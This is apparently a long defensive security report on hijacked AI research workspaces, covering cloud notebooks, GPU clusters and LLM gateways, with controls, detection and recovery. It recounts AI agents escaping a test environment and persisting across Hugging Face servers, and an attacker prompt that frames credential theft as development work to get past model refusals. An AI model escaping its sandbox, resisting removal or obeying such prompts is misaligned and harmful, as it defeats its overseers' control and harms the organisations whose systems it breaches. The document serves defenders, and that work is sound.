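Schneier on Security asks why the US authorities haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A prosecutor would have to meet the law's requirements on knowledge and intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

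### Criminal campaigns reported in autumn 2026

Criminals have combined agents with more traditional preparation. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker's campaign, which took place between April and June and which Google reported in September.

The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud, then built a system of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. SiliconANGLE reports that prepared playbooks guided the search for credentials, while the agents fixed problems and changed network addresses without an operator. One attack can therefore use both a prepared script and a live agent, which makes Clark's distinction between them less clear in practice.

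Because the traffic came from the first victim's addresses, it looked legitimate, and the later victims' records would point to the first victim.

Another agent was designed to run on other people's models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Symantec set up a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer, attackers sent it their agent's complete prompt, expecting a model to carry out the instructions.

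The prompt told the model to look for new targets, steal credentials and databases, and install cryptocurrency miners. It allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and described about 74 tools, including one for attacking Jupyter. To overcome refusals, it described stealing passwords and keys as ordinary development work and cast the model as a companion devoted to the operator.

This is better evidence of an agent than the commands in the Marimo case, because the attackers' instructions explicitly describe one. But the honeypot never ran the instructions, so they show what the attackers wanted but not whether it would have worked. Symantec recorded more than 127,000 outside requests during the monitoring period, but that is not a count of agent attacks, because most came from people or programs looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys or searching for settings files.

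A third campaign targeted PaperCut, software that organisations use to manage printing. Ticong (2026), in *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*, reports that the security company GreyNoise found hundreds of agents exploiting two flaws in the software. The agents compromised at least 440 servers, 204 of them at educational organisations. The attackers developed the intrusion first, then used agents to repeat it at that scale. The targets were print servers, but the same approach would work against any widely used notebook software with a known flaw.

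### What an agent adds

Speed is the advantage victims notice first, though it can be hard to distinguish from the speed of ordinary automation. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said OpenAI's models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. The spread through Hugging Face's clusters did take hours, but the whole campaign lasted four and a half days. The November 2025 intruder went from a stolen key to administrator rights in eight minutes, and nobody has shown that an agent ran that attack.

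Agents differ more clearly from ordinary scripts in their ability to adapt. When a password fails or a file is missing, a script stops or follows a fixed alternative, while an agent can read the error and try something else. In July, the agents worked from temporary test environments that kept disappearing. Each time they lost one, they downloaded their tools again, created a new identity and restored their communications. Most of their attempts failed, but they could keep trying, and Hugging Face concluded that this volume is what changes the problem for defenders.

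Persistence also makes a partial clean-up less useful. The agents had set up programs across 11 of Hugging Face's servers so that new copies would start after staff deleted the old ones. A human intruder can do the same but has to notice each lost route and spend time replacing it, while hundreds of agents can look for new routes at once.

Clark expects agents to increase the number of attacks mainly by making them cheaper. A criminal who relies on scripts pays for programming time whenever a new kind of target needs a new script. An agent can use its general knowledge of similar software, so the main extra cost is running the model. Symantec's case suggests how an attacker could avoid even that cost, by using an exposed model to plan attacks on others while its owner pays to run it. The attacker still has to find models that are capable enough, and loses access when an owner notices the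 bill or closes the server.

Agents spread mostly through familiar weaknesses. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator used familiar techniques in July, though with new speed and autonomy. Elastic says its existing detection rules watch for this kind of behaviour, but it sells security software and has an obvious interest in saying so. Detection is also only part of the problem, because Hugging Face's tools produced warnings that did not reach the on-call staff in time.

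As well as exploiting familiar mistakes, the July agents found flaws in Hugging Face's dataset service that its developers had not fixed, so installing updates would not have been enough to keep them out. A skilled person might have found the same flaws, but agents can search for flaws in many places at once. Once inside, the agents relied heavily on credentials with excessive permissions, which would have been just as useful to a human intruder.

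The May attack began by exploiting a flaw that Marimo's maintainers had disclosed 32 days earlier. Updating the notebook would have closed that route to a person, a script or an agent.

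## Which access controls limit the damage?

A firewall or a login makes it less likely that a stranger gets into a workspace, while a narrow execution role or a low GPU quota limits what an intruder can do once inside. These limits are especially important because a firewall often can't stop an attacker who uses stolen keys or malicious packages.

### What a default notebook can reach

Suppose the hospital created Ines's notebook years ago with SageMaker's quick set-up, and an administrator later gave its execution role access to every storage bucket. SentinelOne found that older default roles already had that access. With the default permissions, its researchers could also list every password and key in AWS Secrets Manager, read some of them, download all the account's container images and manage the users of web applications that relied on Amazon's login service.

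In one demonstration, researchers used a notebook to create a user and add it to a group of IT administrators, whose members could manage cloud users, machines and storage. This worked only because the account had such a group, but it shows how a role can lead to powers beyond those in its own list of permissions.

The table applies these permissions to the hospital. Its files, quota and model are invented.

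| Resource | What code in Ines's notebook can do |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Read, change and delete them |
| The hospital's other files, such as invoices and letters | Read, change and delete them |
| Stored passwords and keys | List all of them and read any marked for SageMaker |
| Container images | Download all of them and replace those with "sagemaker" in their names |
| User accounts in the hospital's web applications | Create an account and make it an administrator |
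| The pneumonia model that doctors use | Replace it |
| GPUs | Start 64 H100s, the quota across two regions |
| The internet | Send data anywhere |

At October's AWS price of $5.97 per GPU-hour, 64 H100s would cost the hospital about $9,170 a day.

### Private access with a login

A private notebook has no address on the public internet, so Ines first connects to the hospital's network. She then logs in with her hospital account and a second proof of identity, such as a prompt on her phone. Either step would have kept out the ShadowRay attackers, who submitted jobs to clusters that anyone could reach.

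This control mainly inconveniences people outside the network. A university colleague who helps with the X-ray model needs a hospital account and a connection, and may wait weeks for them. The control doesn't stop malicious code that is already running inside the network, as the code in the LiteLLM packages was. An intruder who gets in that way can do everything in the table.

### A separate identity for each person and project

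When several people share an account, a thief needs only one password to reach everything the group uses. Single sign-on gives each person one company account for many systems, so an administrator can close all of that person's access at once. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on data from thousands of the monitoring company's customers, found that 63% of organisations relied exclusively on single sign-on for AWS's web console, up from 55% in 2024.

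Projects need separate identities too. If Ines spends Thursdays on a bed-planning project, a second notebook with its own role keeps an intruder in that project away from the X-rays. But she then can't easily combine data from the two projects, and the administrator has more roles to maintain. Administrators often forget to delete old roles. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 73% of SageMaker roles were inactive.

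An inactive role is dangerous if an intruder can assign it. According to AWS, its full-access policy for SageMaker lets a user assign any role in the account to the service. The security company Elastic treats this as a way to gain extra permissions, and its detection rule *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* flags users who assign a role they have not used in the past week. Unless the hospital limits which roles each person may assign, an intruder in the bed-planning notebook could start a new notebook with the X-ray role.

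### Least privilege for the execution role

Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its task requires. Ines's role needs permission to read the X-rays, save results in one folder, fetch one container image, start training jobs and publish finished models. It doesn't need permission to delete X-rays or create users in the hospital's web applications.

The administrator can record which permissions the role uses over a few weeks, then remove the rest. This misses permissions needed only for rare tasks. If Ines rebuilds the dataset once a year, she will discover the missing permission on the day she needs it, and an administrator under pressure may restore the old, broad policy. A quick way to request one extra permission for a few days makes that less likely.

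A policy can also separate SageMaker's secrets from a company's other secrets and still let one team read another's. SentinelOne's researchers had two SageMaker domains, which are meant to keep teams apart. With the default role, they could not get a key for the software that manages the company's infrastructure, because the key lacked the right name or tag. But they could get a key that belonged to the other domain, because its name began with "AmazonSageMaker-".

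An attacker with a narrow role can also get around its limits if it lets them start or edit a program that runs under a broader role. The November 2025 intruder became an administrator by editing a Lambda function. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles AWS Defaults Lead to Service Takeover* describes a similar route through Glue, Amazon's data-processing service. Glue jobs typically run under a default role, which may be able to read more storage than the attacker can.

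Cloud providers sometimes leave customers to narrow broad default permissions. In April 2026, researchers showed that an attacker who compromised an AI agent on Google's Vertex AI could extract the agent's credentials and reach the owner's stored data. Google responded by updating its documentation and recommending that customers supply their own account with narrower permissions, according to the *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) from Orca Security, which sells cloud security software.

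Even a role that grants only the permissions a job needs can't protect the data that job uses. Ines has to read the X-rays to train the model, so an intruder in her notebook can read them too.

### Short-lived credentials

Code in a cloud workspace usually gets its role's credentials from the metadata service, which the machine reaches at a fixed internal address. These credentials expire within hours, and the machine fetches new ones automatically. Researchers hardly notice, although old software may need changes. If a thief copies the credentials and the hospital then shuts the notebook down, the copy soon stops working. But a thief who can still use the notebook can keep fetching new credentials.

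In the first version of Amazon's metadata service, a program could obtain the credentials with one simple request. An attacker who could trick a web application into opening an address of their choice could make it fetch the credentials. Orca Security says this weakness enabled the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One. The second version, IMDSv2, requires a program to request a temporary token first, which a tricked application usually can't do.

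An earlier edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* notes that Azure and Google Cloud enforce similar protection by default, while AWS customers historically had to turn it on for each machine. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that about half of AWS machines enforced IMDSv2 in 2025, and that older machines were less likely to. But IMDSv2 does little against somebody who already has a terminal in Ines's notebook, because that person can make both requests it requires.

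Long-term keys are a bigger problem because they work until somebody cancels them. Datadog found that the share of AWS users with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. AI services have added new kinds of long-term key. Nearly half of the organisations that use Gemini through Google Cloud have such keys, compared with 17% of those using Amazon Bedrock. Azure creates them by default for its AI service, and 97% of organisations keep that default. Pasting a key into a notebook takes a developer seconds, less time than setting up a role.

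The hospital can also set up a data perimeter, which rejects requests from outside the hospital's network even if they use valid credentials. The attacker in the May 2026 Marimo intrusion used stolen credentials to send requests from 11 outside addresses, and a perimeter could have blocked all of them. It would not stop an intruder who sends requests from the notebook itself, and it can lock out staff who travel.

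Datadog found data perimeters at 55% of organisations on AWS, up from 40% in 2025. That figure probably overstates the protection, because Datadog counted any organisation with relevant conditions in at least one policy, and most organisations set them on individual storage buckets. Only 2.3% used the main type of policy that can cover many accounts at once.

### No root access by default

Without root access, an intruder has more trouble hiding processes, turning off security software or changing the machine's firewall, so mining programs are easier to find and remove. Researchers also can't install system software themselves, but they can usually still install Python packages in their own folders. The hospital can offer a few machine images with the common tools already installed.

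Turning off root access has no effect on the execution role. An ordinary user of the notebook can still get credentials from the metadata service and copy the X-rays.

### Limits on outgoing connections

A notebook on a private network can send all its outgoing traffic through a gateway that allows only approved destinations. This blocks most reverse shells and stops miners from reaching their pools and malware from sending stolen passwords to unapproved addresses. The March LiteLLM malware sent the data it stole to a web address that resembled the project's own, which a list of approved destinations would probably not have included.

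This control affects researchers every day because they constantly download packages, models and datasets. An organisation can reduce the disruption by running a mirror, an internal copy of the public package index. A mirror can also hold back new releases for a day or so. Datadog found that 60% of organisations were running package versions less than 24 hours old. PyPI offered the malicious LiteLLM versions for three hours at most, so a one-day delay would have kept them out.

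The same delay can leave a known flaw unpatched. The first attack Sysdig recorded on Marimo came less than ten hours after the advisory, so administrators need a way to release urgent fixes early.

Attackers can also send data through approved destinations. If the list includes GitHub, an intruder can upload files to their own GitHub account. If it includes Amazon's storage service, the intruder can copy the X-rays to a bucket in another customer's account, unless the hospital restricts the connection to its own buckets. Datadog found that 19% of organisations had set conditions on such private connections. The mirror can also have flaws. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through the software that supplied their packages.

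The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre takes a more open approach, giving users of its Alps machine internet access. According to Schuppli and colleagues, it relies on monitoring and bans bulk downloads from websites that have not agreed to the traffic. This suits a centre with thousands of unpredictable needs and staff to watch the traffic, but a hospital with neither would be safer with a list of approved websites.

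### GPU quotas and blocked regions

Cloud providers set separate quotas for each region and machine type. A customer can keep its quotas low and block regions it doesn't use. If the hospital allows only eight H100s in one region, an intruder can spend about $1,146 a day on H100s instead of $9,170.

Blocking regions also limits LLMjacking. Brucato's estimate of $46,080 a day assumed full use of one model in four regions. Blocking three of them would have cut the maximum to $11,520 a day.

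A low quota makes Ines wait. She may need 64 GPUs for one week before a deadline, and if nobody lowers the raised quota afterwards, it gives no protection for the rest of the year. A quota also limits how many GPUs can run at once, not how long they run, so eight GPUs mining cryptocurrency for a month would still cost about $34,400. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to request a higher quota. A block on regions works best when the hospital sets it from an account that the notebook can't reach.

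### Separate accounts for development and production

Giving each environment its own cloud account creates a stronger boundary than using separate roles within one account. An identity in the development account can't access the production account unless somebody grants it permission. Without that grant, an intruder who exploits forgotten permissions in development can't directly control a production model, such as one that doctors use.

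The boundary slows ordinary work. Ines has to move each finished model across it, and the hospital has to maintain two sets of machines and permissions. She still needs realistic data. The hospital can give her copies of the X-rays without patients' names, but the copies remain sensitive.

Some companies run workloads in the account that controls all the others. Datadog found that 14% of organisations ran machines in this management account in 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, although 96% used AWS's system for managing several accounts. One compromised machine there can expose the whole organisation. An intruder in the development account can also send a doctored model to the release system if that system automatically accepts whatever the account sends.

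### Write protection and signatures

Write protection stops anyone from replacing a published version. Ines can publish version 12 of the pneumonia model but can't alter version 11. A registry of container images can similarly refuse a second image with the same name and version. In MITRE's case study of exposed registries, where researchers found 1,453 different AI models, an attacker could have uploaded a doctored image under its old name, and refusing duplicates would have blocked the upload.

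A signature helps when someone changes the model files without going through the registry, as Hawkins did in SageMaker. The release system calculates a checksum, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. The diagnostic software checks the signature and checksum before loading the model and rejects an altered copy.

The check is quick, but somebody has to approve each release and protect the signing key. If Ines's role can use the key, an intruder in her notebook can sign anything. Signing similarly failed to protect LiteLLM's users in October 2026 because the attacker used the project's own release system to sign the malicious version. Signing also can't detect a model that an intruder altered during training. The hospital needs a second person to approve each model, using results from tests run outside Ines's workspace.

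### Isolation on shared GPUs

Several teams or customers may share a machine with expensive GPUs. Giving each its own machine is the safest arrangement but also the most wasteful. Some Nvidia GPUs can be split into sections with separate memory and processors, which isolates users much better than having them take turns on one GPU.

Containers reduce waste but share the host's operating system. In 2025, Wiz found a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in the Nvidia software that gives containers access to GPUs. An attacker with a malicious container could use it to take control of the host machine and reach other customers' data. Patching fixes such a flaw, but a cloud provider can't predict where the next one will be, so customers with very sensitive data may prefer to pay for a whole machine.

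The Swiss centre divides Alps into clusters for different communities and is adapting its storage to match. Jobs on a Ray cluster aren't isolated from one another, so the hospital would also need separate clusters for teams that shouldn't see each other's data.

### The notebook after each change

In the next table, the hospital adds one control at a time and keeps the earlier ones.

| Resource | At the start | Narrower role | Outgoing limits | Lower quota | Separate accounts | Approval and signing |
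|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Read, change, delete | Read | Read | Read | Read copies without names | Read copies without names |
| Other files | Read, change, delete | Save results | Save results | Save results | Save results | Save results |
| Passwords and keys | Many | One | One | One | One | One |
| Container images | Read all, replace some | Read one | Read one | Read one | Read one | Read one |
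| Web application users | Create administrators | None | None | None | None | None |
| Doctors' model | Replace | Replace | Replace | Replace | Replace through the release system | Propose a new version |
| H100s | 64 | 64 | 64 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Internet | Anywhere | Anywhere | Approved services | Approved services | Approved services | Approved services |

The narrower role changes five of the eight rows, more than any other control. But it doesn't reduce the GPU bill, and the doctors' model remains exposed because Ines's job includes publishing models. The table omits private access, short-lived credentials and the removal of root access because they don't change what the role can reach.

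After all the changes, an intruder could still read the copied X-rays, perhaps send them out through an approved service, and run up a bill of $1,146 a day. This would still be a serious incident, but the intruder could no longer delete the hospital's files or change a diagnosis without a second person's approval.

### How common are weak settings?

The best figures come from companies that sell products to fix the problem. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) puts the figure for root access on SageMaker notebooks at 91%. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) gives it as 90.5%, and Daily Guardian's *Cloud AI Workloads Found Critically Vulnerable* says the data ran from December 2022 to November 2024. Orca Security's *2024 State of AI Security Report* (2024) put the share that had not disabled root access at 98%.

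| Weak setting | Earlier figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Root access on SageMaker notebooks | 98% (Orca Security), 90.5% (Tenable) | 75.8% (Orca Security) |
| IMDSv2 not required on SageMaker notebooks | 77% (Orca Security) | 47.9% (Orca Security) |
| Direct internet access from SageMaker notebooks | | 74.6% (Orca Security) |
| No private network of the customer's own for SageMaker | | 70.8% (Orca Security) |
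| Administrator rights on a SageMaker notebook | | 6.3% (Orca Security) |
| Overprivileged default account on a Vertex AI notebook | 77% (Tenable) | |
| Overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services can use | | 18% (Tenable) |

These figures are shares of organisations with notebooks, except in the last row, which covers organisations in general. ITPro's *AI is putting your cloud workloads at risk* explains that each Google notebook gets its default account from the ordinary virtual machine it runs on.

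The fall in root access and missing IMDSv2 is encouraging, and Orca Security (2026) attributes it to organisations treating AI systems more like production systems. Some of the fall could come from a change in Orca's customers, since the company doesn't say that it followed the same organisations across reports.

Administrator rights are the most dangerous of these settings, because an intruder in a notebook that has them could take over the whole cloud account. They are also the least common, found at 6.3% of the organisations using SageMaker. That is only about 15 organisations, since Orca studied just over 1,200 and 19.5% of them used SageMaker.

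Orca also says that 80% of SageMaker customers have all five of its main insecure defaults. Cloud Security Alliance lists these as root access, no IMDSv2, direct internet access, no customer-owned private network and no encryption with the customer's own key. Only 47.9% lack IMDSv2, so at most 47.9% can have all five, and the true share could be much lower. The 80% figure is therefore wrong or measures something else.

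### What official guidance and AI laboratories recommend

MITRE's July 2026 release of ATLAS has 37 mitigations, some of which correspond to the hospital's controls.

| Hospital's control | Closest ATLAS mitigation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access to X-rays and models | Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005) | Covers models and data, but not the role's other permissions |
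| Signatures and checksums | Code Signing (AML.M0013) and Verify AI Artifacts (AML.M0014) | Close match |
| Isolation and outgoing limits | Segmentation of AI Agent Components (AML.M0032) | Written for agents' tools and data sources |
| GPU quota | Limit AI Workload Resource Consumption (AML.M0036) | Limits a request, job or workflow, not the number of machines an account may start |

Three of the 37 mitigations in ATLAS mention least privilege, and all three concern AI agents. The advice applies equally to notebooks, but someone searching ATLAS for notebook settings would have to infer that.

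ATLAS also recommends encrypting models and other sensitive data (AML.M0012), but encryption wouldn't hide the X-rays from an intruder in Ines's notebook. Amazon's storage service decrypts a file for any role that has permission to read it and use its key, and Ines's role needs both permissions. Orca Security's description of encryption as "the one control that protects data even after a breach" is therefore too generous in this case. Encryption with the hospital's own key helps when the stolen identity can read the file but can't use the key.

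Government guidance supports most of the same controls but doesn't prescribe notebook settings. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), CISA and agencies in other countries, advises developers to control access to models, data and training systems during research as well as after release, and to separate environments that hold sensitive code or data. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and partners including CISA and the NCSC, recommends strict access controls, verified models and isolated storage for model weights.

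NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) divides large shared machines into zones for user access, management, computing and storage, so that operators can protect each according to its purpose. In August 2025, NIST also proposed security controls for AI systems, including some for AI developers. These documents help administrators decide what to protect, but administrators still have to turn them into policies for a particular cloud.

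AI laboratories describe stricter controls around their most valuable models. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI said it blocked outgoing connections from its research environment except to approved destinations, and required more than one person to approve access to model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes similar approvals and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

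A limit on copying speed works because the weights of large models are huge. At 10 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 28 hours to copy, which gives staff time to notice. Ines's pneumonia model might be only 100 megabytes, which an intruder could copy in ten seconds, so the hospital can learn more from the laboratories' approval rules than from their speed limits.

Both documents are the companies' own accounts of their security. The July escape from OpenAI's test environment shows that a lab with such policies can still leave a way out.

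### Do strict controls drive researchers to unmanaged machines?

Researchers who can't get their work done on an approved system may use a personal laptop or a cloud account they pay for themselves. The hospital then can't see the machine or limit its permissions, and may not know that it holds patients' data. This worry is realistic, because users at the San Diego centre went back to unencrypted notebooks when the secure methods took extra work.

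Orca Security cites 2025 IBM research in which 20% of breached organisations attributed the breach at least partly to shadow AI (AI tools that staff use without approval). Breaches involving shadow AI cost $670,000 more on average. But these figures cover all kinds of AI tools, not only notebooks, and they don't show that strict rules caused people to use unapproved tools. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI may also have weak security in general.

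One response is to make the approved workspace easier to use than the alternatives, as San Diego did with its automatic encrypted links. The Swiss centre lets users bring software environments in familiar container formats and offers documentation, a Slack channel and weekly drop-in sessions. Schuppli and colleagues admit that public centres struggle to find the staff and money for such services. They also report that users want very different things, from low-level control to ready-made services, so no single workspace will satisfy everyone.

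Some controls also interrupt researchers less than others. Ines would never notice that her role could no longer create users in the hospital's web applications, and she would rarely notice a block on regions she doesn't use. Limits on outgoing connections and the loss of root access interrupt her much more often. A hospital worried about driving its data scientists away could start by restricting the execution role and using separate accounts, then limit outgoing connections once it has a package mirror that works well.

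It can also match the controls to the data. A notebook that uses only public images doesn't need the restrictions of one that reads X-rays, as long as the two have separate roles and networks. Ines could then try new tools freely in the open notebook and would have less reason to copy patients' data to her laptop.

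## How is a hijacked workspace noticed and recovered?

An intruder in a research workspace is hard to notice because researchers do many of the things an intruder does. Ines runs a GPU at full power overnight, downloads huge files and runs code that nobody has reviewed. Any of these would justify an alert on a payroll server, but in her notebook the alerts would go off every day, and the hospital's security staff would soon stop reading them.

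### Why intruders blend in

*Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an attack on a cluster in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A malicious package arrived in a container running an AI model, and 86 seconds later the container's cloud credentials had left the cluster. The cluster's records included the package's installation, but programs on such clusters install packages thousands of times a day, and security teams have learned to ignore these installations. The records also included the malware's request to the metadata service, but it looked the same as a request from a legitimate program.

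Jupyter makes monitoring even harder. The browser and server exchange messages over an encrypted connection, in a protocol that is hard for even advanced network monitors to interpret, according to *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy*. Jupyter's own logs mostly help developers find performance and usability problems. The survey proposes building a recorder into the kernel to log every command. This would help investigators, provided the log was sent to another machine, because an intruder with root access could edit a local copy.

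### What the machine and its connections reveal

The hospital can compare GPU use with the jobs its researchers have scheduled. It shouldn't rely on the cluster's own dashboard, since ShadowRay 2.0's miners could run while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use. On one such machine, Lumelsky and Elbaz found 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory in use. A tool that reads memory use directly from the GPU could have exposed the mismatch. But a miner is harder to distinguish from real work on a cluster that is always busy, and an intruder who only copies passwords barely uses the processor.

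Outgoing connections are a better sign of mining because a miner has to keep contacting its pool. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) reports that Darktrace noticed a hijacked LiteLLM gateway on 12 June by its repeated connections to known mining infrastructure. ShadowRay 2.0's operators encrypted their mining traffic and sent it through the port that secure websites use. The destination was still visible, so checking it against a list of known pools could still have revealed the mining, although such a list misses new pools and private relays.

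Theft is harder to spot because a password fits in one short message. Microsoft (2026) investigated an intrusion in which the attacker copied the database behind a LiteLLM gateway and sent it out in small pieces. Another of the attacker's programs stole credentials from the gateway and could switch between three ways of sending data if one was missing or blocked. If the hospital allows only approved destinations, any attempt to reach another address stands out, even when the message is tiny.

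Monitoring changes to notebook start-up scripts causes fewer false alarms than monitoring heavy computing, because administrators seldom edit the scripts. CraftedSignal's *AWS SageMaker Notebook Lifecycle Configuration With Suspicious Script Content*, a brief from a threat-monitoring service, describes a detection rule that searches new or altered scripts for typical attack code, such as a reverse shell. The brief describes a match as strong evidence of an attempt to plant malware, but gives no figures for false alarms. Attackers often encode their scripts to disguise them, so the hospital should review every change, even if it doesn't match the rule.

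Attackers also hide in places other than start-up scripts. In another of Microsoft's cases, the attacker altered the start-up files of RAGFlow, a program that lets AI models search documents. A cloud audit log wouldn't record that change because the files were inside the container. Finding it would take a tool that watches files on the machine.

### What the cloud account records

A cloud audit log lists requests to the provider, such as creating a user or starting a machine. Amazon's version, CloudTrail, delivers entries about five minutes after a request on average, but AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* says this time isn't guaranteed. CloudTrail delivers only the kinds of event the customer has selected. Creating a user is a management event, while reading a file in a storage bucket is a data event. If the hospital records only management events, its log could show a new administrator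 but not the theft of its X-rays.

The log also records the role that made a request but not the person using it, so when an intruder uses Ines's notebook to fetch X-rays, the entry looks like one of hers. It becomes suspicious if the same credentials are used from an unfamiliar network or for something she never does. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* reports that the GuardDuty security service used both signs to recognise stolen credentials in a campaign that began in November 2025.

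The miners in that campaign also left earlier signs. Before starting anything, they looked up the victims' quotas and sent repeated test requests, which check whether an account has permission to start a machine but don't start it. Test requests are free and easy to overlook, but they are a good reason for an alert in an account that rarely makes them.

New machines are easier to notice. The attackers created 14 groups of machines, each with a target of 20 and a maximum of 999, so they requested 280 machines at once and allowed for nearly 14,000. An alert for any new GPU machine, or for any machine in a region the hospital doesn't use, would have gone off immediately. A large laboratory that starts hundreds of machines a day would need a more selective alert. Neither alert would detect an intruder who mines on a GPU that is already running.

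Model-invocation logs record requests to language models, and sometimes the prompts and answers. The intruder in the November 2025 attack on AWS checked that this logging was off before running any models. But the audit log recorded that check, so a customer can treat the check as a warning even without the invocation log. Brucato and Clark also recommend an alert when somebody runs a model that nobody in the account normally uses. This alert works well for a hospital with one approved model, but less well for researchers who compare new models every week.

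Billing alerts can catch costs that every other alert missed, but they arrive late. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass the limit before it notifies the customer. If an intruder started all 64 H100s in the hospital's original quota just after an update, the bill could reach about $4,600 in 12 hours. Billing alerts also don't help against a thief who copies the X-rays, because copying them adds almost nothing to the bill.

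### Why counting requests by address fails

A common rule raises an alert when one internet address sends too many requests in a short time. If the limit is ten requests a minute, an attacker who sends 100 requests through 100 addresses never triggers the alert, because each address sends only one. The November intruder used a tool that changed the address for every request, and the attacker in the May 2026 Marimo intrusion spread a burst of requests over 11 addresses. Blocking the addresses one by one doesn't help either, since the attacker may never use them again.

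Counting by credential instead would have exposed the Marimo burst, but the November intruder controlled 19 identities and sometimes used one role to take on another. Investigators can follow that kind of attack only by tracing each session back to the identity that started it.

Clark argues that defenders should look for what an attacker is trying to achieve, such as reading credentials or gaining administrator rights, because an AI agent can vary its commands for each target. The hospital could set an alert for whenever anyone reads several stored passwords within a minute, whatever address or identity they use. An administrator doing maintenance would sometimes trigger it.

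Microsoft similarly recommends combining signals. A package installation in Ines's notebook means little on its own, and so does a request to the metadata service. If the notebook then contacts an unknown address and its credentials appear on another network, the four events together deserve an urgent response. The alert still has to reach someone, and Hugging Face's system fell short at this step in July 2026.

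### Attack times and detection times

The attack times below run from the start of each attack, and the log and budget times from the activity they record.

| Time | What attackers did | What defenders had |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | Stole a container's cloud credentials | |
| About 5 minutes | | An AWS audit log entry, on average |
| 8 minutes | Went from a stolen key to administrator rights | |
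| Within 10 minutes | Had miners running in AWS customers' accounts | |
| About 4½ hours | Were trying AWS keys stolen through LiteLLM | |
| 8–12 hours | | The next update of an AWS budget |
| About 14 months | | The discovery of ShadowRay 2.0, if it began in September 2024 |

In the eight-minute attack, the log entry for the attacker's first request would typically have arrived with about three minutes left. A person would have had to notice it, understand it and cancel the right credentials in that time. An automatic response could be fast enough, but it could also lock out a researcher who was doing something unusual for a good reason.

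AWS, which sells GuardDuty, says the service identified every stage of the mining campaign and alerted customers quickly. AWS doesn't say how long the miners ran before customers received the alerts or acted on them.

### What only a limit can stop

No alert would have helped in the 86-second attack, because the credentials were stolen before an average log entry could arrive. Only controls set up beforehand could have helped, such as a narrow role or a block on unapproved destinations. In the mining campaign, the attackers kept starting machines until they had used up the victims' quotas.

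An organisation can also set rules for all its AWS accounts that allow only certain language models and types of machine, as Brucato and Clark recommend. These rules apply even to administrators of member accounts, so they would still hold after an intruder gained that level of access.

Spending limits are less reliable than they sound because many only send a warning. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an attack on Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant. The attacker used a forgotten API key in a published project to send more than 60,000 requests overnight. The bill exceeded both Davies's $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap.

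Since July 2026, Google has offered a preview of cloud budget spend caps that pause a chosen service when its estimated cost reaches a limit. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says the caps for AI services take effect within minutes. But Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that enforcement isn't instantaneous and that customers pay for any excess, and it advises setting the cap slightly below the true limit.

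Each cap covers one service in one project, so an organisation with many projects needs many caps. Caps are useful against LLMjacking, but they don't work against a miner on a rented GPU because they don't stop machines that are already running. Anyone with the right billing permission can lift a cap, so the hospital should not give that permission to Ines's role.

### Isolating the workspace and cancelling its credentials

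If the hospital finds an intruder in Ines's notebook, staff should first cut the machine's network connections but leave it running. This stops the intruder from giving commands, copying more data or collecting new credentials. Deleting the machine would do the same, but it would destroy the evidence of when the intruder arrived and what they could read, which the hospital needs for every later step. Staff should then copy the disk, the logs and, if possible, the contents of memory to an account the intruder can't reach.

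At the same time, they should cancel every credential that code in the notebook could read, including passwords pasted into cells, keys in environment variables and anything the execution role could fetch from the password store. Cancelling only the credentials known to be stolen is risky, because copying a password from a file may leave no trace. Staff also need to reject the role's existing sessions, since temporary credentials can work for hours after a thief copies them.

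A replaced credential can keep working until someone cancels it. If the hospital issues a new password for the tracking server but doesn't cancel the old one, the intruder can still log in. SOCRadar traces the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM to a credential that had been replaced but still gave some access. The October attack also began with a key that LiteLLM's developers had never cancelled.

The hospital's staff can cancel old credentials immediately, but should put the replacements only on a clean machine. The attacker who altered RAGFlow had set it to copy each AI service key as a user entered it, so an administrator who replaced the keys on that machine would have given the new ones to the attacker.

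### Why a patch doesn't remove an intruder

A patch closes the flaw an attacker came through but leaves everything the attacker added. Microsoft found that the LiteLLM intruder had installed a login key, scheduled tasks and programs that restarted themselves, and had marked some files so that ordinary deletion would fail. Updating LiteLLM would have removed none of these. On clusters hijacked by ShadowRay 2.0, a scheduled task downloaded the malware again every 15 minutes, so deleting the miner would have helped only briefly.

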